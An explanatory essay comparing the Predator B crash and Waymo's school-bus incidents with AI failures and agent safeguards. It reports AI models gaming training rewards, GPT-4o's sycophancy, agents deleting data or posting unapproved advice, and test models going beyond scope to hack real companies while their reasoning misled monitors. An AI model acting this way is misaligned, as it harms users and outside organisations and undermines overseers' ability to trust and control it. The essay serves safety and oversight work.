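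The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The camera console's main display was not showing engine data, and the same alarm tone sounded for every fault. A technician who heard it thought it meant the loss of a satellite link, according to the NTSB factual report quoted in SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*. The pilot concluded that the camera console had frozen too. Recorded data later showed that the console was working, and the NTSB judged that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognized the failure. In July 2004, a Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a very similar aircraft after cutting its fuel while switching positions.

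### The lost-link procedure

An unmanned aircraft needs a plan for losing its radio link. Before each Predator B mission, operators loaded a lost-link profile, a route and altitude that the aircraft would fly on its own until the link returned. This is a drone's nearest equivalent to safe mode, but it can't last as long. The aircraft could not land without a link, so it would crash somewhere along the route if nobody restored the link before the fuel ran out.

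At Nogales the crew started this procedure on purpose. The technician believed that both consoles had frozen and switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would climb to 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) and follow its stored route while the crew looked for the problem. The aircraft turned onto the route but could not climb without engine power, and it soon sank too low for the radio link, which needed a clear line of sight. The instructor came in shortly after the switch-off and saw that the console's controls were in the wrong positions, but neither that station nor a mobile one nearby could reach the aircraft.

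The procedure was designed for a healthy aircraft with a broken link, but the crew gave up a working link to an aircraft whose engine had stopped. Skipping the checklist was an omission. Believing that the camera console had frozen was a mistake in James Reason's sense, and it probably deprived them of their best chance of recovery.

The other defences failed together because they depended on the engine for electricity. Once on battery power, the aircraft shut down equipment, including its satellite link, to save energy. That link could have provided limited control. The automatic ignition worked only when the satellite system was on, and no on-board program could reopen the fuel valve. The transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic controllers, also shut down. Controllers expected the aircraft to be at 15,000 feet, but it was gliding down through airspace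 not reserved for it. Neither they nor the pilot declared an emergency.

Pilots entered an altitude for the lost-link profile at take-off, but the correct altitude depended on where the aircraft was. One pilot flew to an area that needed a higher altitude without changing the setting, and did not understand what would happen if the link failed there. There was no standard method for keeping lost-link routes away from towns, and CBP had changed some profiles without telling the controllers.

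The NTSB's statement of probable cause names the skipped checklist and the absent instructor. Most of its 22 recommendations, 17 of them to CBP, deal with the equipment and the organization instead. It asked CBP to:

- have General Atomics modify the system to prevent accidental engine shutdowns;
- add clear warnings for critical faults, ranked by urgency;
- plan lost-link routes that end in a safe place to crash;
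- provide a way to restart the engine without a line of sight;
- keep the transponder powered after an engine failure;
- have a backup pilot, or someone equally able to help, readily available;
- find out why the consoles kept freezing.

After the crash there was also a proposal to block any transfer of control while the lever positions on the two consoles did not match. This lock works even when the pilot is rushing, so it seems a better defence than a reminder to use the checklist. The NTSB could not assess the proposal because CBP and General Atomics had not released the design details.

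A lock on transfers would not prevent every accidental shutdown. In August 2006 another Predator crashed in Nevada after its pilot tried to retract the landing gear but pressed the wrong switch and turned off the engine, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predator accident report released*. A two-step command for stopping the engine in flight would have been more useful in that case.

### How robotaxi assistance works

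Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When one of its cars meets something it can't interpret, it can send a question to a remote assistant, and the car's software takes the answer into account in deciding what to do. The engineering standard that the NTSB cites defines remote assistance as "information or advice" from a person elsewhere, as distinct from remote driving. Waymo says the car stays in control throughout and doesn't have to follow the answer.

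The car has to be able to react without help because a remote assistant would be too slow. Two seconds would be a fast response for someone who first had to look at a screen, and in that time a car moving at 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) covers 15 metres. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at about that speed hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car braked to under 6 miles per hour before the impact (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). The child had minor injuries. After the collision, an assistant in a Michigan office called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

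### The wrong answer in Austin

Eleven days earlier, an assistant in the same Michigan town had given a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the sequence, based partly on video from the bus:

1. At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus.
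2. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped. Three other vehicles passed the bus from behind.
3. The car asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo car.
5. The assistant answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed.

Nobody was hit. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet determined a probable cause. It has published the exchange but not what the assistant could see. The lights may have been hard to see, or the assistant may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that they were off, but both are guesses. The question was ambiguous, because "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have shown which the assistant believed, and might have made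 a careless answer less likely.

The car had acted correctly before it requested help, but whatever check it made on the answer did not stop it from driving on. This is a general weakness of remote advice, because a car requests help when its assessment is uncertain, which is also when it has the least basis for rejecting the answer.

Suppose the car estimates a 50% chance that the signals are on, and assistants get one answer in a hundred wrong. A "No" lowers that chance to 1%. If the estimate had started at 95%, the same answer would lower it only to 16%. If wrongly passing a bus is a thousand times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should go only when the chance is below about 0.1%. In both cases, it should therefore wait and get a second opinion, ideally from someone who doesn't know the first answer.

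### A software fix for a different fault

Most of Waymo's disclosures about its cars and school buses concern software errors. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes a feature meant to keep its cars from blocking buses. After an update that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025, the feature could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this and no collisions. It finished installing a correction in all 3,067 affected cars on 17 November.

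The violations continued. Blad reported that by late January, Austin's school district had recorded 23 that school year and Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the correction was in place. It has not published how many of them involved an assistant. In the January case, the car waited for the bus at first, so the correction may have worked there, but it was not designed to protect the car from a wrong answer.

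Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). That is encouraging, but part of that period fell in the summer holidays, when school buses run much less.

### Command or advice

The Predator B carried out a command to cut off its fuel while on patrol. If its software had been able to check whether a fuel cut-off made sense in normal flight, the engine would probably have kept running. A robotaxi that receives advice instead of commands can make such a check before it acts. The remote assistant may also understand an officer's gestures or an odd roadblock, while the car measures distances and monitors all directions at once. If their errors are fairly independent, each can catch some of the other's.

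But a machine that can reject wrong instructions will also reject some correct ones. Suppose assistants give 10,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the car rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 2% of the correct ones. It then acts on 10 wrong answers and refuses 198 correct ones. If it can recognize only 20% of the wrong answers, because it asks only when it is unsure, it acts on 80 and still refuses 198 correct ones. A refusal may only delay the car at the roadside, or it may leave it standing on a railway crossing. A pilot with an engine fire needs the fuel cut-off to work at once.

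A veto also makes it harder to say who was responsible for an error. An assistant may answer less carefully, expecting the car to catch mistakes, while the car's designers may rely on the assistant to settle what the software could not. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo what role assistants play and what criteria they or the car use to decide whether it may pass a stopped school bus. Because Waymo runs the whole service, knowing who was responsible matters less for deciding which company answers for an error than for deciding whether to fix the software, the wording of the questions or the assistants' training.

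A reasonable compromise is for cars to obey any command to stop, except where standing still is dangerous, but to make their own check before obeying a command to go. A person can then stop a car that has missed a danger. Aircraft have no equally simple rule because they can't stop in the air. Their designers have to decide for each command whether obeying or refusing it is riskier. Designers of AI agents face much the same choice over whether an agent should question its orders.

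### What companies publish about errors

Calculating an error rate for remote assistance would require knowing how many right answers and how many wrong answers the car followed, and how many of each it refused. In its public statements on school buses, Waymo gives none of these counts. It reports citations, collisions and comparisons with human drivers, which measure how the whole service performs. When a car refuses a wrong answer, no citation results, so outsiders can't tell how often the car's check works.

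Even the overall rate is uncertain. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January that its cars safely handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If the number was similar the previous autumn, the 12 citations over seven weeks would mean about one citation per 1,200 encounters at 2,000 encounters a week, or one per 5,000 at 9,000 a week. Both figures leave out violations that no camera or police officer recorded.

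Waymo believed that its November update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse. The published counts are too limited to settle the disagreement. Human drivers are also not a demanding standard, since five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin too.

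Regulators have asked for better figures. NHTSA asked for the number of times each car had met a stopped school bus, the time of every call for assistance in an incident, and video of the assistant's involvement. In its separate inquiry into the Santa Monica crash, it asked how often the cars had driven through school zones, but that answer is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how self-driving companies use remote assistants, according to the trade magazine School Bus Fleet.

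## 2019 to 2026: wrong instructions given to AI systems

A robotaxi assistant answers one question for one car, but an AI model's developers give it instructions that can affect all its users. During training, they set a numerical objective, and software adjusts the model to score well on it. After training, they write a system prompt, text that the software puts before every conversation. They also decide which tools, files and networks the model can access. A mistake in any of these can be a wrong command in the same sense as one sent to a spacecraft.

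### A reward with the wrong sign

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to continue pieces of text in a positive tone. People rated samples of its output, a second model learned to predict their ratings, and the training software adjusted the language model to raise the predicted rating. The software also subtracted a penalty when the output drifted too far from ordinary language, since a model trained on ratings alone can end up writing gibberish that happens to score well:

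score = predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text

Ziegler and colleagues report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that they reorganized some code and introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Usually this would have produced incoherent text, which anyone would notice at a glance. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, and together the two changes trained the model towards:

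score = −predicted rating − penalty for unnatural text

The model kept writing fluent English but shifted towards text that people would rate lowest. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the opening was innocent. Wrong signs had likewise caused a correction on Hitomi to increase the error.

The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the assembly line, could have prevented the outcome by letting any rater stop the training. A rater could have seen that the output was wrong without knowing about the bug.

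This was a slip in Reason's sense, and a cheap one, because the researchers could throw the model away and train another.

Developers can also stop a training run partway and return to a saved copy of the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 because the model had begun to collect rewards without doing the assigned work. For example, it wrote notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned this, and changed the training tasks.

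By that spring Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to the tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as loopholes and wrong settings. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, a familiar problem for flight teams.

### GPT-4o: a fault that users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, went wrong without any such slip. The company wanted the model to make better use of feedback, among other things, and added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

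OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that each change in the update had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had also tested the combined version before release, with these results:

- Automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
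- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem.

OpenAI had to weigh good figures against a vague unease, and it launched because of the figures. The small trial resembled a staged rollout, but it judged the model by user approval. A faulty router update produces errors in the first machines that receive it. Flattery can instead raise a model's ratings, so a larger trial might only have made OpenAI more confident.

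The company then reversed the update in steps:

1. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday.
2. It watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving.
3. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm.
4. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable.

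On 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-launch tests and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the measurements look good. This gives the expert testers' impressions more weight. It will presumably delay some harmless updates, but none of the company's other checks detected this fault.

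### Grok: old instructions back in use

A wrong system prompt can take effect at once, with no training. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages. xAI traced them to a software change that had restored outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts Grok was answering. The company said the change was live for 16 hours. xAI suspended Grok's replies, removed the old instructions and apologized. It did not have to retrain the model, because the fault was only in the text and code around it. As in the Voyager 2 error, operators had accidentally put an old version into use.

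### When an agent can delete things

An AI agent with access to live systems can delete data when it is given a poor instruction. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that Amazon's AI coding tool caused at least two outages at Amazon Web Services in 2025 by making erroneous changes, including deleting an entire coding environment. In early 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, gave an agent called OpenClaw control of her personal computer, and it nearly wiped out her email inbox.

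Three errors can contribute to such a loss. The user may give a bad instruction, such as "clean this up" without saying what to keep. Somebody may have given the agent permission to delete live data when the task needed only a copy. And the agent may do something that no sensible reading of the instruction allows. The instruction was probably at fault if a careful human assistant would have deleted the same files, and otherwise the agent probably was. Narrower permission would have limited the damage in both cases, and permission is the only one of the three factors that an operator can settle completely in advance. OpenClaw could put Yue's inbox at risk only because she had given it control of the computer.

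When several errors contribute to an incident, companies tend to name just one. *Meta, AWS blame human error after AI agents go rogue* (Braue, 2026) describes an internal agent at Meta that answered an employee's technical question without waiting for approval. The advice was wrong, and an engineer followed it, causing a serious security incident. The engineer made an error, but the agent had also given wrong advice and posted it without approval, which whoever set it up had allowed it to do. Norman's complaint about Phobos 1, that blaming the person leaves everything else unchanged, applies here too. Amazon went further than blaming human error. According to Futurism, its leaders acknowledged in March 2026 that AI-assisted changes were disrupting the company's main retail business, and promised more oversight of how such changes go live.

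### Tests that were open to the internet

AI developers test whether new models can break into computer systems so that they can prepare safeguards before release. In a "capture the flag" exercise, a model looks for a secret piece of information, the flag, on another machine in a simulated network. Developers run these tests without some of the safeguards in their released products to measure what the model can do. The test's safety then depends largely on the simulation having no way out.

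On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that three of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organizations in incidents going back to April. These models had an open connection to the internet, so they had not broken out of an isolated environment.

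The tests ran in environments built by Irregular, a company in Tel Aviv that tests models for several developers. Anthropic told the models in its prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access, but did not limit where they could look for the flag. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the machines were online. Irregular sometimes gives models internet access on purpose, since real attackers have it. Evidently nobody checked that the prompt matched the environment before the tests began.

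Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes a further error in one scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a target company. They normally checked that such names were not in use, but they missed a little-known website with the same name, and in a handful of runs, models targeted the real site. Such a check can also go out of date, because anyone can register a matching name later. Irregular now intends to repeat the check before each run.

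In another test, the target machine would run for only 24 hours, but the exercise went on longer. When the model, an internal research version, found its target gone, it looked elsewhere and entered outsiders' systems. Anthropic later replayed this run with one addition to the instructions, a command for ending the task if the environment had failed. The model then gave up within four turns every time. Omitting this command was harmless as long as the exercise went to plan, much like the omission in NEAR's abort sequence.

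### One supplier, several developers

Other developers soon reported similar incidents in tests run by Irregular. OpenAI disclosed one on 4 August, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration and Evidence* (2026). Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model had exploited a real website after being told it was in a simulation.

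Meta's disclosure, a day later, concerned its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, quote a Meta spokesman who attributed the access to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Meta had learned of the incident from Irregular. According to a report quoted by Willison (2026), Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran.

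Irregular's spokesperson told Bloomberg that Meta's incident involved the same fault as Anthropic's, and a person familiar with OpenAI's incident said much the same about it. At least three developers therefore relied on one company's settings, so having several customers did not provide several independent checks.

Irregular and Anthropic differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular says the issue began with a single test scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Both may be right if Irregular means the scenario with the matching name, but in that case the open connection affected other scenarios too.

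### Months to notice, a day to find

Anthropic began looking on 23 July and found its first three incidents the next day. The earliest dated from April, so nearly all the delay came before Anthropic realized it should look. The two affected organizations that Anthropic could reach had not detected the intrusions either.

Irregular says the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns, and because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks by design. Consistent with this, Anthropic found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. It had generally reviewed only a sample of such records afterwards. If it had drawn 1% of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been 1 − 0.99⁶, or 5.9%. With a 10% sample, the chance would have been only 47%.

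The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

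A simple alarm on any outside connection during the tests would have done more than any of these searches. In the run that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published the harmful software that affected outsiders at about the 1,400th. The alarm would have given someone well over a thousand actions to stop the model.

### The operators' error and the model's

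In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, largely because the models kept describing the real systems as simulated in their written reasoning. In September it partly withdrew that judgement. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the run one piece at a time, and they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly judged the systems to be real for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing, and that the company had relied too much on what the model said it believed.

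Such reasoning serves operators as a form of telemetry, but here it was misleading. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on reasoning that indicated nothing real was at stake. The reasoning could not have misled a monitor that recorded only network connections.

The open connection only partly explains what the models did. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but continued because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. The prompt didn't specify which systems the exercise included. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorized, the model went ahead much less often.

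Anthropic also measured how long a reminder lasts. It replayed the Mythos 5 run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a message that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

These replays suggest that an operator can't rely on stating a limit once. They were replays of a run in which the model was already committed to a course of action, so they don't show how well a limit stated at the beginning would have worked.

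### What the companies changed

Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It paused cybersecurity tests run by outside companies and resumed them after writing new rules. Under these rules, the companies should confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, check that the exercise can be solved, state which systems are in scope, and monitor each run live so that they can end it if the model goes outside that scope. For its own tests, Anthropic built software that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

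The rules also change the wording of prompts. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If a model is told it has no internet access but finds that it does, it has a reason to treat real systems as simulated. An instruction not to access the internet still applies in that case.

Irregular disabled the affected test, reviewed its logs and promised to agree on each test's settings with its customers in writing. It also set up an internal team to challenge the company's assumptions about containment.

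### How quickly people noticed, and what they could undo

| Case | Time to notice | Who noticed | What the operators could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed reward, 2019 | Until the training run ended | The researchers | Everything, by training again |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About two days after full release | OpenAI, partly from users' feedback | The model, within about two days |
| Grok, 2025 | Within 16 hours | Users of X and xAI | The instructions, but not the effect of the posts |
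| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Up to about seven months | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | The open connection, but not the intrusions |

Faults in GPT-4o and Grok were discovered within days because large numbers of people saw them. The public did not see the tests. Their operators expected attacks in the logs, and the organizations under attack did not know that a test was taking place. Anthropic might have missed the incidents for much longer if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

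How much the operators could undo depended mainly on whether the effects had spread beyond their own systems. The site that hosted Mythos 5's harmful software removed it automatically within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model copied user data in bulk and deleted records belonging to a real company. The company can change its passwords and perhaps restore the records from a backup, but it can't reverse the copying. Victims also can't start repairs until they know about the intrusion, and on 30 July Anthropic was still trying to reach one of the three organizations.

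## 2016 to 2026: applying these practices to AI agents

In December 2025 engineers at JPL used an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, to choose the routes for two drives by the Perseverance rover on Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). A signal took about twenty minutes each way, so the engineers had to find any mistake in the plan before they sent it.

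Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that engineers gave Claude data from years of driving the Perseverance rover. Claude studied orbital images, joined ten-metre segments into a route, criticized and revised its own work, and wrote the commands in the rover's command language. JPL then checked more than 500,000 variables by running the commands through the simulation it uses every day, and engineers reviewed the result.

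The rover drivers made only minor changes to Claude's route. In one narrow corridor, ground-level pictures showed the sand ripples on either side more clearly, and the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. Anthropic says Claude had not seen those pictures, but JPL says it used the same imagery as human planners. If Anthropic is right, the drivers improved the route because they had information Claude lacked. In their accounts, neither Anthropic nor JPL names the person who approved the uplink.

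Two successful drives are little evidence of reliability. If half of all such drives failed, two in a row would still succeed one time in four. *EgoPathBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models plan routes from a camera's viewpoint, gives a reason to keep checking AI-planned routes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra planned a successful route in 14% of cases, or 24% when the instructions told it where to stop. The models in that test had far less help than Claude had with the rover, so the results are weak evidence of how Claude would perform on Mars. JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time they need to plan a route. Checking would then be a larger share of the work, and a busy team might try to save time on it next.

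Most AI agents have no such team. They can take dozens of actions in an hour while working for one person, who may be busy with something else.

### Previews and plans

A preview shows the operator what an action would change before the action runs. Previewing a change to a file is easy because software can work out the new version without saving it. Previewing is harder when a tool acts on somebody else's system. ToolEmu, a test system from 2024, emulates the tools so that developers can watch an agent make risky choices without consequences. Like a spacecraft simulator, it can't show effects that the emulation leaves out. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that, before an agent acts, looks for a way to reverse the planned actions. It checks the plan against the information it has about the current state but does not simulate the complete state that would result.

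The agent can also describe its whole plan and wait for approval. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Some of that gap must come from taste, since a user may reject a safe plan because it is clumsy. But a plan is also easier to compare with what the user wanted. A user who has lost track of why the agent needs to run a line of code may be unable to judge the request.

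### Approval prompts

An approval prompt resembles a two-step command: the agent proposes an action and a person releases it. Most of the proposed actions are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test how people respond to a harmful one, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a programming study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

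The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was comparing the testers with "auto mode", a feature it wanted to make standard. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, examines risky actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

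The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six of them. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Together they stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first is fast and errs towards blocking, and the second is slower and rechecks whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two together wrongly blocked 0.4%. The second stage also released some dangerous actions. The full system missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 9% to 30%.

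The classifier receives the user's request and the agent's next action but not the agent's explanation, so the explanation can't mislead it. Similarly, a nurse who checks a dose before hearing a colleague's answer can't be swayed by that answer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not mean that the agent can overwrite the work's history.

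Among real-use sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so different kinds of work may explain part of the difference.

A quarter of interactive sessions already started with all permission checks switched off, and nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approve some commands automatically. For them, auto mode adds a check where there was none. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his programming but goes back to approving each action when the work affects other teams.

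Rival products work similarly. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats that use it are interrupted at least once.

Experienced users tend to supervise by interrupting. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. This can work well, but only if someone is watching and has time to notice a problem before it causes harm. The engineer who uses auto mode for everything often runs three or four sessions at once and checks on them when he needs to.

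### Limited permissions

Limiting an agent's access protects people who have stopped paying attention. For instance, a user can let an agent read email but not send it. Many of the teams surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) said they restricted their agents' autonomy and environments to make them reliable enough to use.

The right limit is hard to choose in advance. If it is too tight, the agent keeps asking for more access, and the user starts approving those requests by habit too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a partial solution called Progent, which can narrow an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to widen them. An agent that chooses its own permissions may ask for far too much. When an Anthropic employee told Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full control of the account, and auto mode blocked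 the request.

*ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a trial in which agents changed the settings of a shared network. Giving them simpler, higher-level commands made them more reliable but did not change the rate of damage to other users. The network itself kept its users apart, so an agent's mistake could not spread. The trial had at most 20 runs in each condition, which is too few to detect rare damage.

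The importance of limits depends on how often agents take actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool, by its customers' agents. Claude rated 0.8% of the calls (about 8,000) as irreversible. It also rated 73% as appearing to have a person involved in some way and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard. If an agent made 100 calls in a task and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible call would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or 55%. In practice, such calls probably cluster in certain tasks, such as answering customers.

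Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, counted the tools themselves and put 115 of 536, or 21.5%, in their least reversible class. This is consistent with the 0.8%, since agents mostly use tools that read or edit files. People also disagree about what is reversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with an AI system's help, he kept 75, raised 67 and lowered six.

### Undo and transactions

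Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *GoEX* that people find it easier to judge the result of an action than to judge code before it runs. Their system therefore lets the agent act first and gives the user a way to undo the action. Before an agent deletes an email, for example, the system could save a copy. For actions that can't be undone, it relies on limited permissions. The user still has to notice the mistake, whereas a router with a confirmed commit restores its old settings if the operator does nothing.

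Later systems hold back whatever they could not undo. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, treat a whole task as one transaction, a term from databases for a group of changes that all take effect or all fail:

1. The agent's changes to files go into a separate copy.
2. Messages and other outward actions wait in an outbox.
3. When the agent has finished, the software traces the information behind each change and message, and checks the whole task against the user's wishes and permissions.
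4. It then makes the changes permanent and releases the messages, or discards them all.

Checking the whole task can reveal harm that checking each step separately would miss. Suppose an agent is investigating a system failure. It reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes the log, and writes a message to the team. Each step is normal, but together they may send the key to people who should not have it.

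Chen and colleagues ran 45 risky tasks of this sort. Without protection, all 45 ended in a violation. Methods modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon took a median of about four milliseconds to roll back. The result is impressive, but the team designed both the system and the test, and a system that misses one risky task in twenty on average would still have about a one in ten chance of stopping all 45. An outbox also can't help with a task that depends on a reply, because the recipient can't reply until the message is sent.

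Once an action has left the outbox, the operator can at best compensate for it, as a shop does with a refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes Planarian, a system that saves the local state and records a compensating action for each remote change. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that some effects cannot be compensated for, and that reversing one agent's actions may disturb those of other agents working at the same time.

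Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. That state must have been saved in full, the agent or its user must have the authority to put it back, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring can do damage. In one of their experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer later changed a different paragraph. Putting back the saved file undid the agent's edit but also erased the other writer's work. A method that merged the versions preserved both but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. *DART* (2026) does not roll back a step if completed later work depends on it.

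A restored agent may also repeat a payment because it no longer has a record of sending the first one. Spacecraft receivers use message numbers to identify and discard repeats, but an agent seldom words its second request exactly like the first, so the payment service may treat it as new. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, therefore recommends recording irreversible actions and reusing the recorded results after a restore. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any rollback.

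### Stopping when contact is lost

A spacecraft tries to restore contact when its command-loss timer runs out, but an AI agent that loses contact with its operator should usually stop, because it can do more harm by continuing than by waiting.

Claude Code has a fairly similar rule. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If the agent is running where the software can't ask the user, the software ends it. The rule is triggered by blocked actions, not by the user's silence, so an agent whose actions all pass can go on working long after its user has left.

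An operator could build a real timer from access rights that expire. If an agent's access lasts 15 minutes and only a person can renew it, the agent can act for at most 15 minutes after the last renewal. Some companies want agents to work overnight, so they would have to set the timer to eight hours or more and rely on narrow permissions until it expires.

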